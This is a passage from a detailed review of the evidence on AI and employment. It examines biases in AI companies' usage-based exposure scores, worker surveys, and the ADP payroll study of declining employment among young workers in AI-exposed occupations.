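L is the rise in the score when real exposure rises by one unit. It is above 1 if the platform attracts mainly people from highly exposed occupations, because the score then exaggerates the differences between occupations, and below 1 if the platform underrepresents those occupations. K is the signal-to-noise ratio, the variance of real exposure across occupations divided by the variance of whatever else is in the score.

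A regression coefficient is the covariance of the score and the outcome divided by the variance of the score. Here the covariance is b × L × (variance of real exposure), and the variance of the score is L² × (variance of real exposure) plus the variance of the noise. Dividing both by the variance of the noise gives the formula.

With K = 4, the estimate depends on L as follows:

- L = 0.5 gives 2 / 2, so the estimate is 1.0 times b.
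- L = 1 gives 4 / 5, so the estimate is 0.80 times b.
- L = 2 gives 8 / 17, so the estimate is about 0.47 times b.

Two researchers using the same employment data and method could therefore get estimates that differ by a factor of two because they took their scores from different AI products. The error can also inflate an estimate. With K = 25 and L = 0.2, the result is 2.5 times b. Collecting more conversations from the same users doesn't correct the error, because L stays the same.

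In their own regressions, Yin and Ogut first rescale every score so that one unit equals one standard deviation, a typical distance from the average. The estimate then equals the true effect of one standard deviation of real exposure, multiplied by the correlation between the score and real exposure. The three cases now give 0.71, 0.89 and 0.97 of the true effect, which reverses their order. On this scale, a poor score can shrink an estimate but not enlarge it, and it reverses the sign only if the score tends to be lower where real exposure is higher.

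### One regression with ten scores

Yin and Ogut used 13.1 million records from 2015 to 2024 from the American Community Survey, an annual survey by the US Census Bureau. Each record contains one person's answers in one year. They used difference-in-differences to test whether people in occupations more exposed to AI became less likely to be employed after 2022, relative to people in less exposed ones. They ran this regression with ten exposure scores: three versions of Anthropic's observed exposure, three samples of Claude chat, two samples of Claude's API traffic and two versions of Microsoft's Copilot score.

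The table gives some of the results, as the change in the employment rate, in percentage points, for one standard deviation more exposure.

| Score | Estimate | After reweighting to the workforce |
|---|---|---|
| Observed exposure | −0.139 | −0.010 |
| Microsoft Copilot | −0.191 | −0.110 |
| Share of Claude chat, December 2024 | −0.116 | |
| Share of Claude chat, February 2026 | −0.222 | |
| Share of Claude API traffic, February 2026 | −0.152 | |

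An estimate of −0.139 means about 1.4 fewer people in work per 1,000. Without the reweighted versions, the largest estimate is 1.9 times the smallest. Both come from Claude chat records, fourteen months apart, so a researcher who used the newer records would report almost twice the job loss of one who used the older records.

In a separate comparison, Yin and Ogut recalculated observed exposure using only chat records, then only API records. Chat and the API serve different users and purposes. Anthropic found more coding and office work in API traffic and more education and writing in chat. The chat and API estimates had opposite signs in all three samples. With the February 2026 records, the estimate was −0.076 for chat and +0.055 for API traffic.

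These results show that the choice of records matters, but how much it matters is uncertain. None of the positive API estimates differs significantly from zero, and the estimate is negative when Yin and Ogut use plain shares of API traffic, as in the table. The increase over time also depends on how exposure is calculated. When they apply the formula for observed exposure to each Claude sample, the estimate shrinks from −0.113 with the oldest sample to −0.083 with the newest. A statistical test narrowly failed to reject the hypothesis that all ten employment estimates are equal, but it did reject this for wages, where the estimates vary more.

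The regressions also cover different groups of people. Some scores lack values for some occupations, so the samples range from 8.6 to 12.3 million person-years. These differences may explain part of the spread in the estimates.

It is also unclear whether the more exposed occupations were already following a different trend. Yin and Ogut report that seven scores passed a test for pre-trends, but elsewhere that six of the ten failed it. If six did fail, the estimates from those scores do not cleanly measure AI's effect. Yin and Ogut argue that the spread between scores is still informative. That is fair, because they are testing the scores, not trying to measure job losses.

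### What reweighting removes

Yin and Ogut propose dividing each occupation's score by its representation ratio. A score with a ratio of 9.4 shrinks to about a ninth of its size, and one with a ratio of 0.08 grows more than twelvefold. This shrinks the estimate for observed exposure by 93%, leaving it statistically indistinguishable from zero. The Copilot estimate shrinks by 42% and remains statistically significant. Copilot's mix of occupations is closer to the workforce's, so the theory predicts a smaller correction.

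Yin and Ogut also reweighted the data used to link observed exposure to the government's job projections. Each additional standard deviation of exposure was associated with 0.70 points less projected growth over the decade before reweighting, and 0.38 points less after it.

Heavy use may itself be a sign that AI is useful in an occupation. Programmers may dominate Claude's records partly because Claude does more for them than for cooks, and dividing by the representation ratio removes that information along with the distortion. Yin and Ogut's data are consistent with this. Across occupations, the ratio correlates positively with the share of workers who report using AI at work, at 0.25 to 0.39 depending on the platform. When a score is simply a share of conversations, the division leaves only the share of employment. For computer work, dividing 32% of conversations by a ratio of 9.4 gives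 3.4%, its share of employment.

Dividing programmers' observed exposure scores by 9.4 would be appropriate only if a score grew in proportion to an occupation's conversations. But observed exposure counts a task as covered once it passes a minimum number of conversations, and more conversations about that task do not raise the score. The division therefore corrects for a volume of conversations that had little effect on programmers' scores.

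The reweighted ranking looks odd as a result. Before reweighting, the most exposed occupations include statistical assistants, computer programmers and actuaries. Afterwards, they are customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers. Other evidence makes it reasonable to rank customer service representatives highly, but cashiers rank highly largely because there are many of them and they rarely appear in the records.

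Reweighting occupations to match the workforce also doesn't correct for which tasks people bring to AI within an occupation. Suppose accountants use Claude mostly for spreadsheet formulas, and the accountants who don't use it spend most of their time with clients. Claude's records would then overstate the share of accounting work that involves formulas. Measuring the error would require a representative survey of how workers divide their time, using the same task list as the usage records, and no such survey exists.

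Yin and Ogut treat the original and reweighted estimates as the two ends of a range, in which a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure reduces employment by 0.01 to 0.14 percentage points. The range is valid only if the selection of tasks distorts the estimate in the same direction as the selection of occupations, and they acknowledge that nobody can check this with current data. The 93% figure shows that the estimate depends almost entirely on differences in how much Claude is used for each occupation's tasks, but not that those differences are errors.

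### The user's job is a guess

Yin and Ogut treat the representation ratio as a measure of who is on the platform, but AI companies mostly infer the occupation from the request. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, checked this approach by asking workers directly. Their Real-Time Population Survey is a national online survey of about 5,000 US adults per round. Workers give their occupation, see its ten most important O\*NET activities, and report which ones they do and which they use AI for. Nearly 14,000 workers answered in four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026.

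Across a list of 332 activities, the survey results had a correlation of 0.11 with published data from OpenAI, 0.34 with Anthropic's and 0.10 with Microsoft's. Correlations between the companies' data were little higher, at 0.08 to 0.38. The ten largest activities accounted for 46% to 61% of use in the companies' data and 22% in the survey.

The most likely cause of the mismatch is the step that matches conversations to tasks. About 15% of OpenAI's messages fall under "Edit written materials or documents", but only 2.4% of workers are in occupations whose O\*NET list includes that activity. Lawyers and researchers often edit too, but O\*NET includes their editing in larger activities, such as drafting legal documents or preparing reports. Without information about the user's occupation, a classifier gives a lawyer's editing the generic label, and the conversation counts towards occupations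 that list editing.

A few such labels cause most of the disagreement. One activity accounts for at least half of the total squared difference between the survey and each company's data. When Bick and colleagues merged the 332 activities into nine broad groups, the correlation between OpenAI's and Anthropic's data rose to 0.94. Each company's correlation with the survey rose only to about 0.57, so the detailed labels explain only part of the disagreement with the survey.

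Managers are the clearest example of workers whose occupation is wrongly inferred from their tasks. In a survey of Claude users, Anthropic found that 23% of respondents were managers, although only 4% of Claude sessions match management tasks. When a manager asks Claude to debug a spreadsheet or write an advertisement, the records assign the session to another occupation. Managers make up about 7% of US employment, so their representation ratio is about 0.6 based on sessions and above 3 based on survey respondents.

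Several employment studies, including some that use payroll records, rank occupations by Claude usage. Bick and colleagues conclude that such rankings are likely to be inaccurate. They publish the share of workers in each occupation who report using AI, and suggest using that instead.

When Yin and Ogut replaced observed exposure with survey-reported use in the analysis of job projections, the relationship reversed, and one standard deviation more use was associated with 1.67 points more projected growth. This makes the link between Claude usage and slower projected growth less secure than it looked. It is not evidence that AI creates jobs, because the survey version covers only 270 occupations and the projections are forecasts.

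Worker surveys also have weaknesses. The Real-Time Population Survey recruits from a commercial online panel whose members are paid to take part, and weighting can correct only for characteristics the researchers measure. The survey asks about ten activities, so it misses AI use in other parts of the job. Some occupations have as few as 20 respondents, so their estimates have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way. The reported rate of 61% among construction equipment operators may partly reflect this imprecision.

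Workers also do not report AI that runs unnoticed inside other software, according to *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026), which uses a 2024 survey of European workers. The question in that survey also covers more than generative AI. Still, its rates correlated strongly (0.86) across industries and countries with separate figures on how many firms use AI.

### Hours, non-users and work that disappears

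A task's share of AI conversations doesn't measure its share of working time or of workers. Bick and colleagues express the number of conversations about a task as the product of three things: how common the task is in the economy, the share of people doing it who use AI, and the number of conversations each instance takes. Suppose two tasks are equally common. Half the people doing the first use AI and need one conversation each time, while a fifth of those doing the second use AI and need five. The second task then generates twice as many conversations (0.2 × 5 = 1.0 against 0.5 × 1 = 0.5), even though a smaller share of the people doing it use AI.

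The mix of tasks in usage records also depends on the product. EconoTimes reports that in Anthropic's study of researchers, data analysis made up a larger share of Claude sessions than of working time, and a still larger share in Claude Code, at 48.1%.

Usage records leave out people who don't use AI, who are still the majority of workers. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Equitable Growth, 2026), a short summary of survey results, reports that 45% of US workers used generative AI for their jobs in May 2026, up from 33% in August 2024. Use also varies among people who do the same task. No task has more than 70% of the workers who do it using AI, and fewer than 3% of tasks have more than 50%. Usage records cannot distinguish a task that everyone does with a little AI help from one that a few people do with a lot.

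For research on job losses, the biggest gap in usage records is work that people no longer do. If a translation agency's ten translators each use a chatbot every day, their conversations appear in the records as augmentation use. If the agency then dismisses eight of them and sends its documents straight to an API, the chat records show less translation and the API records show more, but neither shows the dismissals. If the agency switches to another company's model, the work disappears from the first company's data. Yin and Ogut conclude that usage records are better at capturing how AI helps the people still using it than how it replaces people.

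AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, make usage records harder to compare over time. Someone who had ten chats about a market report in 2025 might give the whole job to an agent in 2026 with one instruction. The count falls from ten sessions to one while AI does more of the work. Anthropic changed its methods in June 2026 because, it acknowledged, chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use AI. It switched to continuous samples and merged chat with Cowork. These changes are sensible, but a difference between the February and June figures may come from the method, the product or the users.

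### Who checks the classification

Outsiders can download the totals that the companies publish, but they cannot read the conversations. Microsoft's *Working with AI* cites legal and privacy obligations as the reason for releasing only aggregated scores. This is a good reason, since people tell chatbots about their health and their employers, but it means nobody outside the company can run a second classifier over the same conversations and compare the results.

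That test would be valuable because usage labels could depend on the choice of AI model as much as exposure scores do, and the companies use different models. *Where can AI be used?* (2026) lists Claude for Anthropic's labels, GPT-4o for Microsoft's and GPT-5 mini for OpenAI's. It also lists differences in the level of detail. Anthropic's hand check of 150 conversations is useful, but it was small and the company did it itself.

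The companies that publish usage records also sell the AI tools. In *AI & Jobs*, the advocacy group TechEquity reviews 28 widely cited studies of AI and jobs. It argues that data from AI companies are insufficient on their own, and objects that some studies use the same AI tools that they evaluate. This objection is stronger for some measures than for others. Anthropic, for example, produces many of its figures by asking Claude questions about transcripts. The company gains little if Claude confuses two kinds of office work, but benefits if Claude overstates how often it succeeds.

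The commercial incentives also conflict. A company may want investors to see a product that can do a lot of work, and regulators and the public to see one that helps workers keep their jobs. Nothing in the published work shows that either motive has changed a reported number. But the company chooses which measures to build and which to put in the headline.

### Anthropic's survey of its users

In April, Anthropic (2026) announced a monthly survey, explaining that usage data and labour statistics do not capture how people experience the changes AI brings. The Anthropic Economic Index Survey asks people what their job is, which addresses one of the main weaknesses of usage records. Anthropic links the answers to a random sample of up to 20 of each person's sessions from mid-May to early June. Excluding people with fewer than five sessions leaves about 9,700 people.

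About 30% of respondents in the linked sample work in computer and mathematical jobs, which account for about 4% of US employment, and only 12% are women. Anthropic says the survey does not represent the general population. It also does not fully represent Claude's users, because it leaves out infrequent users and people who do not respond to surveys.

The shortage of women in the sample affects the usage figures as well as the opinions. Among respondents in comparable occupations, the share of sessions that were automated was 7.3 percentage points lower for women than for men. If the same gap applied across the workforce, raising women's share of the sample from 12% to 47%, about their share of US jobs, would lower the average automation share by about 2.6 points. For comparison, automation use fell by only 4 points between August and November 2025.

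Respondents say AI can do more of their work than observed exposure implies. Over a third expect it to be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks within a year. People with at least 15 years' experience put the share AI can do today about 10 percentage points lower than people in their first year do. One in ten think they are likely to lose their own job within a year. That is slightly below the usual US rate of job loss, but many respondents have unusually stable jobs. They are more worried about others, and over a third put the chance that a junior colleague will lose their job above 60%.

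Anthropic also found that the people who delegate most to Claude are the most optimistic about their pay and job security. Delegating may improve their prospects, but people who like AI may also delegate more. The result barely changed when Anthropic controlled for how long each person had used Claude. A more basic problem is that the sample still excludes people who lost a job to AI and cancelled their subscription, so the optimism of current users is weak evidence about how AI affects workers in general.

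### Uses of the records

Usage records are still the most detailed source on what people do with AI. They show new uses within days, while a quarterly survey takes months and covers only the activities on its list. The records work well for questions about active users, such as how the same kind of request differs between chat and Claude Code, as long as the product and the method stay the same.

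Usage records are less reliable for ranking occupations. Yin and Ogut found that 42% of occupations moved to a different quarter of the exposure ranking between the first Claude sample and the one from February 2026. An employment study that sorts occupations this way should at least repeat its analysis with another sample, another company's data and a worker survey.

Usage records can also help estimate AI's effect on the whole economy if researchers combine them with other data. Bick and colleagues show that the gain in output from AI equals the share of all work done with AI multiplied by the average productivity gain on that work. Usage records can supply the mix of tasks needed to calculate that average, provided each task takes about the same number of conversations. The share of work done with AI has to come from a survey that includes people who don't use it.

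## Payroll records on young workers in exposed occupations

Unlike AI companies' usage records, payroll records cover everyone an employer pays, including people who have never used a chatbot. They are also available within weeks and show who worked where, so researchers don't have to rely on workers to remember when they changed jobs. But they contain no information about AI, so researchers have to add a score for each occupation's exposure to it.

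The best-known study of this kind, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), uses records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. They first released it in August 2025 and revised it a year later with data up to June 2026. In the revised study, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations that AI could affect most is 19% lower than it would be if it had grown as fast as employment of people the same age in less exposed occupations.

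### From payroll files to exposure quintiles

ADP handles pay for firms that employ over 26 million people, about one in six US workers. The study uses only firms that appear in the records every month from January 2021 to June 2026, which leaves 3.5 to 5 million employees a month, and it counts only full-time staff under 70. Keeping the set of firms fixed prevents false jumps in employment when a large company changes its payroll provider. For earlier trends, the researchers use a smaller set of firms with records back to January 2018.

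Keeping the firms fixed also skews the sample, because firms that last five and a half years tend to be growing. Employment in the sample rose by 6.3% between November 2022 and June 2026, against 3.1% for US payrolls as a whole. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues let firms enter and leave the sample, total employment fell by 3.7%. The fixed sample leaves out new firms, so it doesn't count a graduate who joins a start-up founded in 2023. It also has very few firms with fewer than ten employees, too many manufacturers and wholesalers, and too few shops, restaurants and hotels. The results by age and exposure look similar when the researchers include part-time and temporary staff, or when they let firms enter and leave.

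The researchers identify each worker's occupation from their job title. ADP has over 7,000 standard titles and assigns each one a government occupation code. About 30% of workers have no title in the data, so the researchers use the worker's last known code or, if there is none, the next known one. They drop anyone who still has no code.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that this filling-in does not drive their findings. The general pattern does hold without it, but the size of the decline changes. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed quintile fell 8% with no filling, 7% with earlier codes only, and 12% with both earlier and later codes. Later codes can fill gaps in November 2022 but not in June 2026, the final month, so using them adds people to the starting month and nobody to the last one. This happens in every quintile, so it probably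 distorts the gap between quintiles less than it distorts the decline within each one.

The researchers then give each occupation its 2023 exposure score, the GPT-4 version of beta, and sort the occupations into quintiles. The least exposed quintile includes housekeepers, freight handlers and construction labourers. Nursing assistants and cooks are in the second, nurses and truck drivers in the third, and lawyers and graphic designers in the fourth. The most exposed quintile includes customer service representatives, accountants, software developers and receptionists.

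The quintile also includes chief executives, its largest occupation, ahead of customer service representatives. That count can't be accurate, so ADP's coding probably puts many other job titles in that occupation. Few people aged 22 to 25 are likely to hold such titles, so the error should matter less for the youngest group than for their managers.

### Employment by age

Total employment in the ADP analysis sample rose by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. Employment in the most exposed quintile rose by about 4%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of widespread job losses from AI.

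Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 2%, while employment in every older group grew, by as much as 11% for those aged 35 to 40. Among the youngest workers, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed quintiles of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three.

The exposed group is at 0.89 of its starting level and the less exposed group is at 1.10. Dividing 0.89 by 1.10 gives 0.81, which is the 19% shortfall. This decline is relative to the less exposed group, and nearly half of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs.

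For every 1,000 young workers in November 2022, about 570 were in the two most exposed quintiles and 430 in the other three. By June 2026, the first group had shrunk to about 507 and the second had grown to 473, for a total of 980. If the first group had also grown by 10%, it would have had 627 workers. The actual number was 19% (120 workers) lower.

Some of the young people missing from exposed jobs may have taken less exposed ones, so the shortfall does not mean that 120 of every 1,000 are out of work because of AI. In the extreme case, everyone who missed out on an exposed job took a less exposed one. AI would then not have changed the total of 980, and without AI both groups would have shrunk by the same 2%. The exposed group would have had 559 people instead of 507, a shortfall of 9%, and AI's only effect would be that 52 people work in different occupations. The true effect could lie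 anywhere between these two cases, or outside this range if the two groups would have grown at different rates without AI.

The number of jobs involved is modest. The sample had about 4.6 million workers in November 2022, and roughly 340,000 of them (7.4%) were aged 22 to 25. An 11% fall in the exposed part of that group is a little over 20,000 jobs.

Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed quintiles grew by about 10%, much better than for the youngest workers. In the three less exposed quintiles, employment grew by between 5% and 16% in every age group, with no clear order by age, so the youngest fell behind only in the more exposed occupations. A general weakness in demand for accounting or customer service is unlikely to explain this, because it should also have hurt older staff. The pattern doesn't rule out causes that affect only new entrants.

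### Comparing occupations

A few large occupations could dominate totals like these. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore also calculated employment growth in each of about 600 occupations and compared the averages across exposure quintiles, giving larger occupations more weight. Among the youngest workers, employment growth was 17.9 percentage points lower in the most exposed quintile than in the least exposed (a coefficient of −0.179). The standard error is 3.6 points, so the plausible range is about 11 to 25 points. The result is close to the 19% only by coincidence, because it is the gap between the top and bottom quintiles and comes from subtracting instead of dividing.

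Compared with the least exposed quintile, employment growth is 14.5 points lower in the fourth quintile but within 4 points in the second and third. Growth therefore drops sharply between the third and fourth quintiles instead of falling steadily as exposure rises. The headline figure splits the occupations at that same point.

The gap shrinks quickly with age. The table shows how far the most exposed quintile has fallen behind the least exposed, in percentage points.

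| Age | Firms present since 2018 | Firms present since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −17.9 | −19.3 |
| 26–30 | −4.8 | −7.4 |
| 31–34 | −1.4 | −3.0 |
| 35–40 | +0.1 | −3.2 |
| 41–49 | +3.1 | +1.7 |
| 50 and over | −0.9 | −1.7 |

Both estimates for the youngest group are clearly different from zero. The estimate for ages 26 to 30 in the larger sample is too, which suggests that the problem extends past age 25. None of the other estimates is distinguishable from zero.

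Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds still rose in about 30% of occupations in the most exposed quintile, compared with about 60% in the least exposed. Under five other exposure measures, including Microsoft's score based on Copilot conversations, young employment in the most exposed quintile fell by a similar amount, 10% to 13%.

In the most exposed quintile, employment of young workers fell by about 21% in the West and 13% in the Northeast, but only 9% in the Midwest and 7% in the South. The fall was about 19% in the states whose workers use Claude most and smallest in the states whose workers use it least. This pattern is consistent with AI causing the declines, but states with many Claude users probably also have many technology employers, so the comparison can't separate the effect of AI from a regional slump in technology hiring.

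### Hiring and separations

Brynjolfsson and colleagues measure hiring and separation rates by comparing each firm's monthly payroll with the previous month's and adding up the workers who appear or disappear over twelve months.

Since 2022, hiring and separation rates have fallen for all ages and all levels of exposure. For young workers in the most exposed occupations, the drop in the separation rate was no smaller than for those in the least exposed ones. A wave of layoffs would have pushed the rate up. The gap is in hiring, which has fallen further for young workers in exposed occupations. Massenkoff and McCrory likewise found in the CPS that young people became less likely to start jobs in exposed occupations.

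A cut in hiring quickly shrinks the 22–25 age group because it spans only four years. In a steady state, roughly a quarter of its workers turn 26 and leave the group every year. In a hypothetical occupation with 1,000 young workers, 250 turn 26 and another 250 leave their employer in a year, and firms hire 500 to replace them. If firms hire 10% fewer, the group shrinks by 5% in a year with no increase in dismissals. The 41–49 group loses a smaller share to birthdays and gains everyone who turns 41, so the same cut in hiring would barely change its size.

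This arithmetic also weakens the case that AI caused the divergence. Any general slowdown in hiring will affect young workers most, and the effect may be larger in exposed occupations, because more of their workers need a degree and so start work at 22 or later. The researchers acknowledge this problem, but reply that the same divergence appears among 18- to 21-year-olds and in occupations where few workers have degrees, where exposed and unexposed jobs recruit at more similar ages. They also found little change in how many people aged out of the group or moved between quintiles.

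Hiring and separations also affect each other. If fewer people quit, a firm has fewer vacancies to fill, so the fall in separations may have caused some of the fall in hiring.

### Automation, augmentation and overall use

If AI replaces young workers, the losses should be larger where people hand it whole tasks (automation) than where they work through tasks with it (augmentation). Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this with the Anthropic Economic Index. For each occupation, they used its share of Claude conversations relative to its size, and the shares of those conversations that were automation and augmentation.

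These measures overlap, because occupations with a lot of Claude use also tend to have more automation use. The researchers therefore put all three into one regression, so that each coefficient compares occupations that are alike on the other two. The table gives the percentage-point change in employment growth for a one-standard-deviation increase in each measure.

| Age | Automation use | Augmentation use | Overall use |
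|---|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −9.8 | +1.6 | −2.9 |
| 26–30 | −3.6 | +1.0 | 0.0 |
| 31–34 | −1.7 | +1.4 | −1.7 |
| 35–40 | −1.4 | +0.4 | −2.3 |
| 41–49 | −0.8 | +2.4 | −2.0 |
| 50 and over | −0.6 | +1.5 | −3.7 |

The estimate of −9.8 for the youngest group (a coefficient of −0.098) is more than five times its standard error, and the effect shrinks steadily with age. Brynjolfsson and colleagues consider this their most direct evidence of how AI affects jobs. They repeated the regression with later data from Anthropic, which include business traffic through the API, and got −8.4 for the youngest group. They also found similar patterns after dropping the occupations with the least Claude use.

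The evidence that augmentation raises employment is much weaker. For the youngest workers, the estimate is small and changes sign with the later data. The +2.4 estimate for ages 41 to 49 is statistically significant in both versions, but both use the same employment records, so the second does not independently confirm the first. With 18 estimates in the table, about one would pass the usual significance test by chance. For people aged 50 and over, higher overall Claude use goes with slower employment growth, though this estimate is imprecise with the later data.

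These findings depend on labels from Claude conversations, which are unreliable for single occupations. In the first version of the data, the occupations with the highest automation shares include accountants and receptionists, which makes sense. But those with the highest augmentation shares include maintenance and repair workers, who are not typical Claude users, as well as registered nurses. The result suggests that young people do worse in occupations where Claude's users delegate more, but it is not a good measure of replacement.

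### Codified and tacit knowledge

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI might affect a 23-year-old accountant and not a 45-year-old one because they rely on different kinds of knowledge. Codified knowledge is written down and taught, such as the rules for booking an expense. Tacit knowledge comes from practice, such as sensing that a client is hiding a problem. Language models learn from text, so they should be good at the first and weaker at the second. New graduates have mostly codified knowledge, and firms have traditionally hired them for routine work that is easy to check. Experienced staff can hand that work to AI and spend more time on work that requires judgement.

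To test this, the researchers asked GPT-5.4-mini, an OpenAI model, to rate 7,514 job titles from 1 to 10 on how much they rely on codified knowledge and on tacit knowledge. The instructions listed mathematics, law and programming as examples of codified knowledge, and negotiation, coaching and mechanical work as examples of tacit knowledge. The researchers averaged the ratings for each occupation and split occupations into those above and below the average on each scale.

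Employment grew more slowly among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations that rely heavily on codified knowledge, and faster among older workers in occupations that rely heavily on tacit knowledge. Both results fit the hypothesis, but the first is no longer statistically significant once the researchers account for the share of college graduates in each occupation. This is unsurprising, because the instructions define codified knowledge as the kind people learn through formal education. The result for older workers remains significant.

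The test is also indirect, because the ratings are for whole occupations, while the hypothesis is about people of different ages in the same job. A 23-year-old accountant and a 45-year-old accountant get the same two scores. A better test would compare the tasks junior and senior staff do, which payroll files don't record.

### Why the headline moved from 13% to 19%

The study has had three headline figures in a year. Part of the increase across them comes from a change of method, so not all of it reflects a worsening over time.

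| Version | Data up to | Method | Headline |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | July 2025 | Comparison within firms | 13% |
| November 2025 | September 2025 | Comparison within firms | 16% |
| August 2026 | June 2026 | Simple comparison of two groups | 19% |

Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the simple comparison gave a gap of 15% with data up to July 2025, so the gap measured that way widened by four points, to 19%, in eleven months. The other two points of the difference between 13% and 19% come from the change in method.

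The first two headlines came from a regression that compares young workers inside the same firm. It controls for each firm's overall ups and downs each month and for its usual mix of exposed and less exposed jobs, so it measures whether exposed jobs shrank relative to others at the same employer. Suppose a firm has 20 young customer service staff and 20 young freight handlers, and later has 16 and 18. The regression would show an 11% fall in the exposed group relative to the other (16/18 ≈ 0.89). If the firm had cut both groups to 16, it would show no relative decline.

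This keeps shocks to particular firms from being mistaken for effects of AI. For example, a company that loses business because of high interest rates may stop hiring everyone, and such companies may employ many exposed young people. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in the November version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, therefore presented the 16% as a decline that such shocks could not explain.

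The within-firm result has since become much less stable. The next table shows it in log points, which are close to percentages for changes of this size, with the p-value in brackets. A p-value of 0.26 means chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about a quarter of the time.

| Quintile, ages 22–25 | August 2025 release | Current data, same filters | Current data, minimal filters |
|---|---|---|---|
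| Most exposed | −11.7 (0.02) | −5.3 (0.26) | −6.8 (0.03) |
| Fourth | −10.5 (0.02) | −12.8 (0.02) | −11.3 (0.003) |

The estimate for the fourth quintile has barely moved, but the estimate for the most exposed quintile has roughly halved and, with the original filters, is no longer statistically significant. Under the old method, the headline figure would now be a decline of 5% to 7% for the most exposed young workers. Reading 13%, 16% and 19% as one series hides this change.

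Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute the change mostly to improvements in their data processing. They corrected how they match ADP's occupation codes to exposure scores and began filling in missing codes. It makes sense that the within-firm estimates would change most. The totals pool hundreds of thousands of young workers, so moving one occupation to another quintile changes them only a little. The within-firm estimates compare young workers in exposed and unexposed jobs at the same employer, which often has only a handful of them. Even the strict filter requires only that a firm's monthly headcounts in each quintile add up to 100 over 66 months, or about 1.5 young workers per quintile in an average month. Recoding one person can substantially change such a firm's numbers.

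The smaller within-firm estimates are not necessarily closer to the truth, because they leave out some effects of AI along with the distortions. If AI leads a software company to stop recruiting graduates for every kind of job, for example, the regression removes that decline as if the firm had just had a bad year. The simple comparison includes both the effects and the distortions. Both methods show an effect in the same direction, which is reassuring, but the true effect could be well below 19%.

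### Without technology firms and computer jobs

A popular alternative explanation is that technology companies overhired during the pandemic and then stopped hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this by removing technology from the data in two ways. For comparison, the coefficient for the most exposed quintile in the full sample of firms present since 2021 is −0.193.

- Without computer occupations it is −0.190.
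- Without firms in information services or computer systems design it is −0.166.

Removing the programmers takes out only eight occupations, all in the top quintile, and makes almost no difference. The pattern among customer service representatives, office clerks and accountants is therefore strong enough to produce the gap without them. Removing technology firms, which also employ salespeople, designers and support staff, shrinks the gap by about a seventh. The technology slump may explain some of the decline, but most of it happened outside technology firms.

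The same checks also help assess the effect of a change in US tax law. For tax years 2022 to 2024, firms could not immediately deduct the full cost of research and software development, which made developers more expensive to employ. This could have reduced hiring in software, but it is unlikely to explain why fewer young people work in other exposed jobs.

### What the researchers claim

In a summary published with the revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results "descriptive patterns, not causal estimates". They cannot yet say definitively whether AI is the cause, but they list several reasons why it may play a meaningful role, including that the losses fall on the young in occupations with more automation use and that the gap was still widening in mid-2026. Controls for interest rates and remote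 work change the estimates little. But the gap shrinks by about half when they account for education, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and the gap is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys.

The November 2025 version of the paper said that exposure to AI had not meaningfully predicted young people's employment before language models spread. The 2026 revision withdraws that claim.

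Outsiders can check only part of this work because ADP's records are confidential, though the researchers publish results by occupation that anyone can download. ADP gives the Stanford lab financial support and may review the study to protect confidential information. Firms are anonymous in the files, so the researchers can't tell which employers have adopted AI. Knowing this would allow a more direct test than comparing occupations.

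### Monthly updates

Since June 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab and ADP's research arm have published the main results monthly on a public dashboard. Its first report, *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), covers 25,000 firms. Since November 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had shrunk by 3.8% a year in the most exposed quintile and grown by 2.0% in the least exposed. Across all ages, employment had grown by 1.1% a year in the most exposed quintile and 2.0% in the least exposed.

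The dashboard also tracks individual occupations. Employment has fallen substantially for young software developers and customer service representatives, but has grown for workers over 35 in the same occupations. Among stock clerks, a less exposed occupation, employment trends differ little by age. Among home health aides, employment has grown most for the youngest workers.

The year-over-year figures vary from month to month. In June 2026, employment of workers of all ages in highly exposed occupations was 0.2% lower than a year earlier, according to Richardson, ADP's chief economist. In July it was 0.1% higher than a year earlier, while employment in the least exposed occupations was up 1.1%, Richardson reported in *Canaries Dashboard*. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds across all occupations was down 1.3%.

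The newest version of the dashboard, which the Stanford Digital Economy Lab updated on 21 October 2026, separates young women from young men.

| Ages 22–25 | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Most exposed quintile, per year since November 2022 | −4.5% | −2.5% |
| Least exposed quintile, per year since November 2022 | +1.3% | +2.7% |
| Most exposed quintile, past year | −5.4% | −3.1% |
| Least exposed quintile, past year | −3.6% | +1.1% |

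Young women do worse than young men at every level of exposure. About 65% of women in the sample work in the two most exposed quintiles of occupations, compared with about 51% of men. The lab attributes most of the gap in outcomes to this difference in occupations.

The employment gap between the most and least exposed jobs kept widening in the past year, but more slowly, especially for young women. Since 2022, young women's employment growth has been 5.8 points a year lower in the most exposed quintile than in the least exposed. In the past year the difference was only 1.8 points, because their employment in the least exposed jobs also fell. For young men it was 4.2 points, compared with 5.2 over the whole period. Exposure to AI can't explain why young women's employment is falling in housekeeping and care work. The least exposed quintile contains only 6.4% of the sample's workers, so a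 single year's change in it could easily reverse.

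## National surveys and government records

The ADP sample covers only employers that use ADP for payroll and have survived since 2021. Government statistics cover every kind of employer, so they can show whether young workers in occupations exposed to AI have fallen behind nationwide. But no government source has monthly data on the occupations and ages of millions of workers, as ADP does.

| Source | What it records | Occupation | Main weakness for this question |
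|---|---|---|---|
| Current Population Survey (CPS) | Monthly interviews with about 60,000 households about work and job search | Yes | Few young people in any one occupation |
| American Community Survey (ACS) | Yearly answers from over a million people | Yes | Long delay before release |
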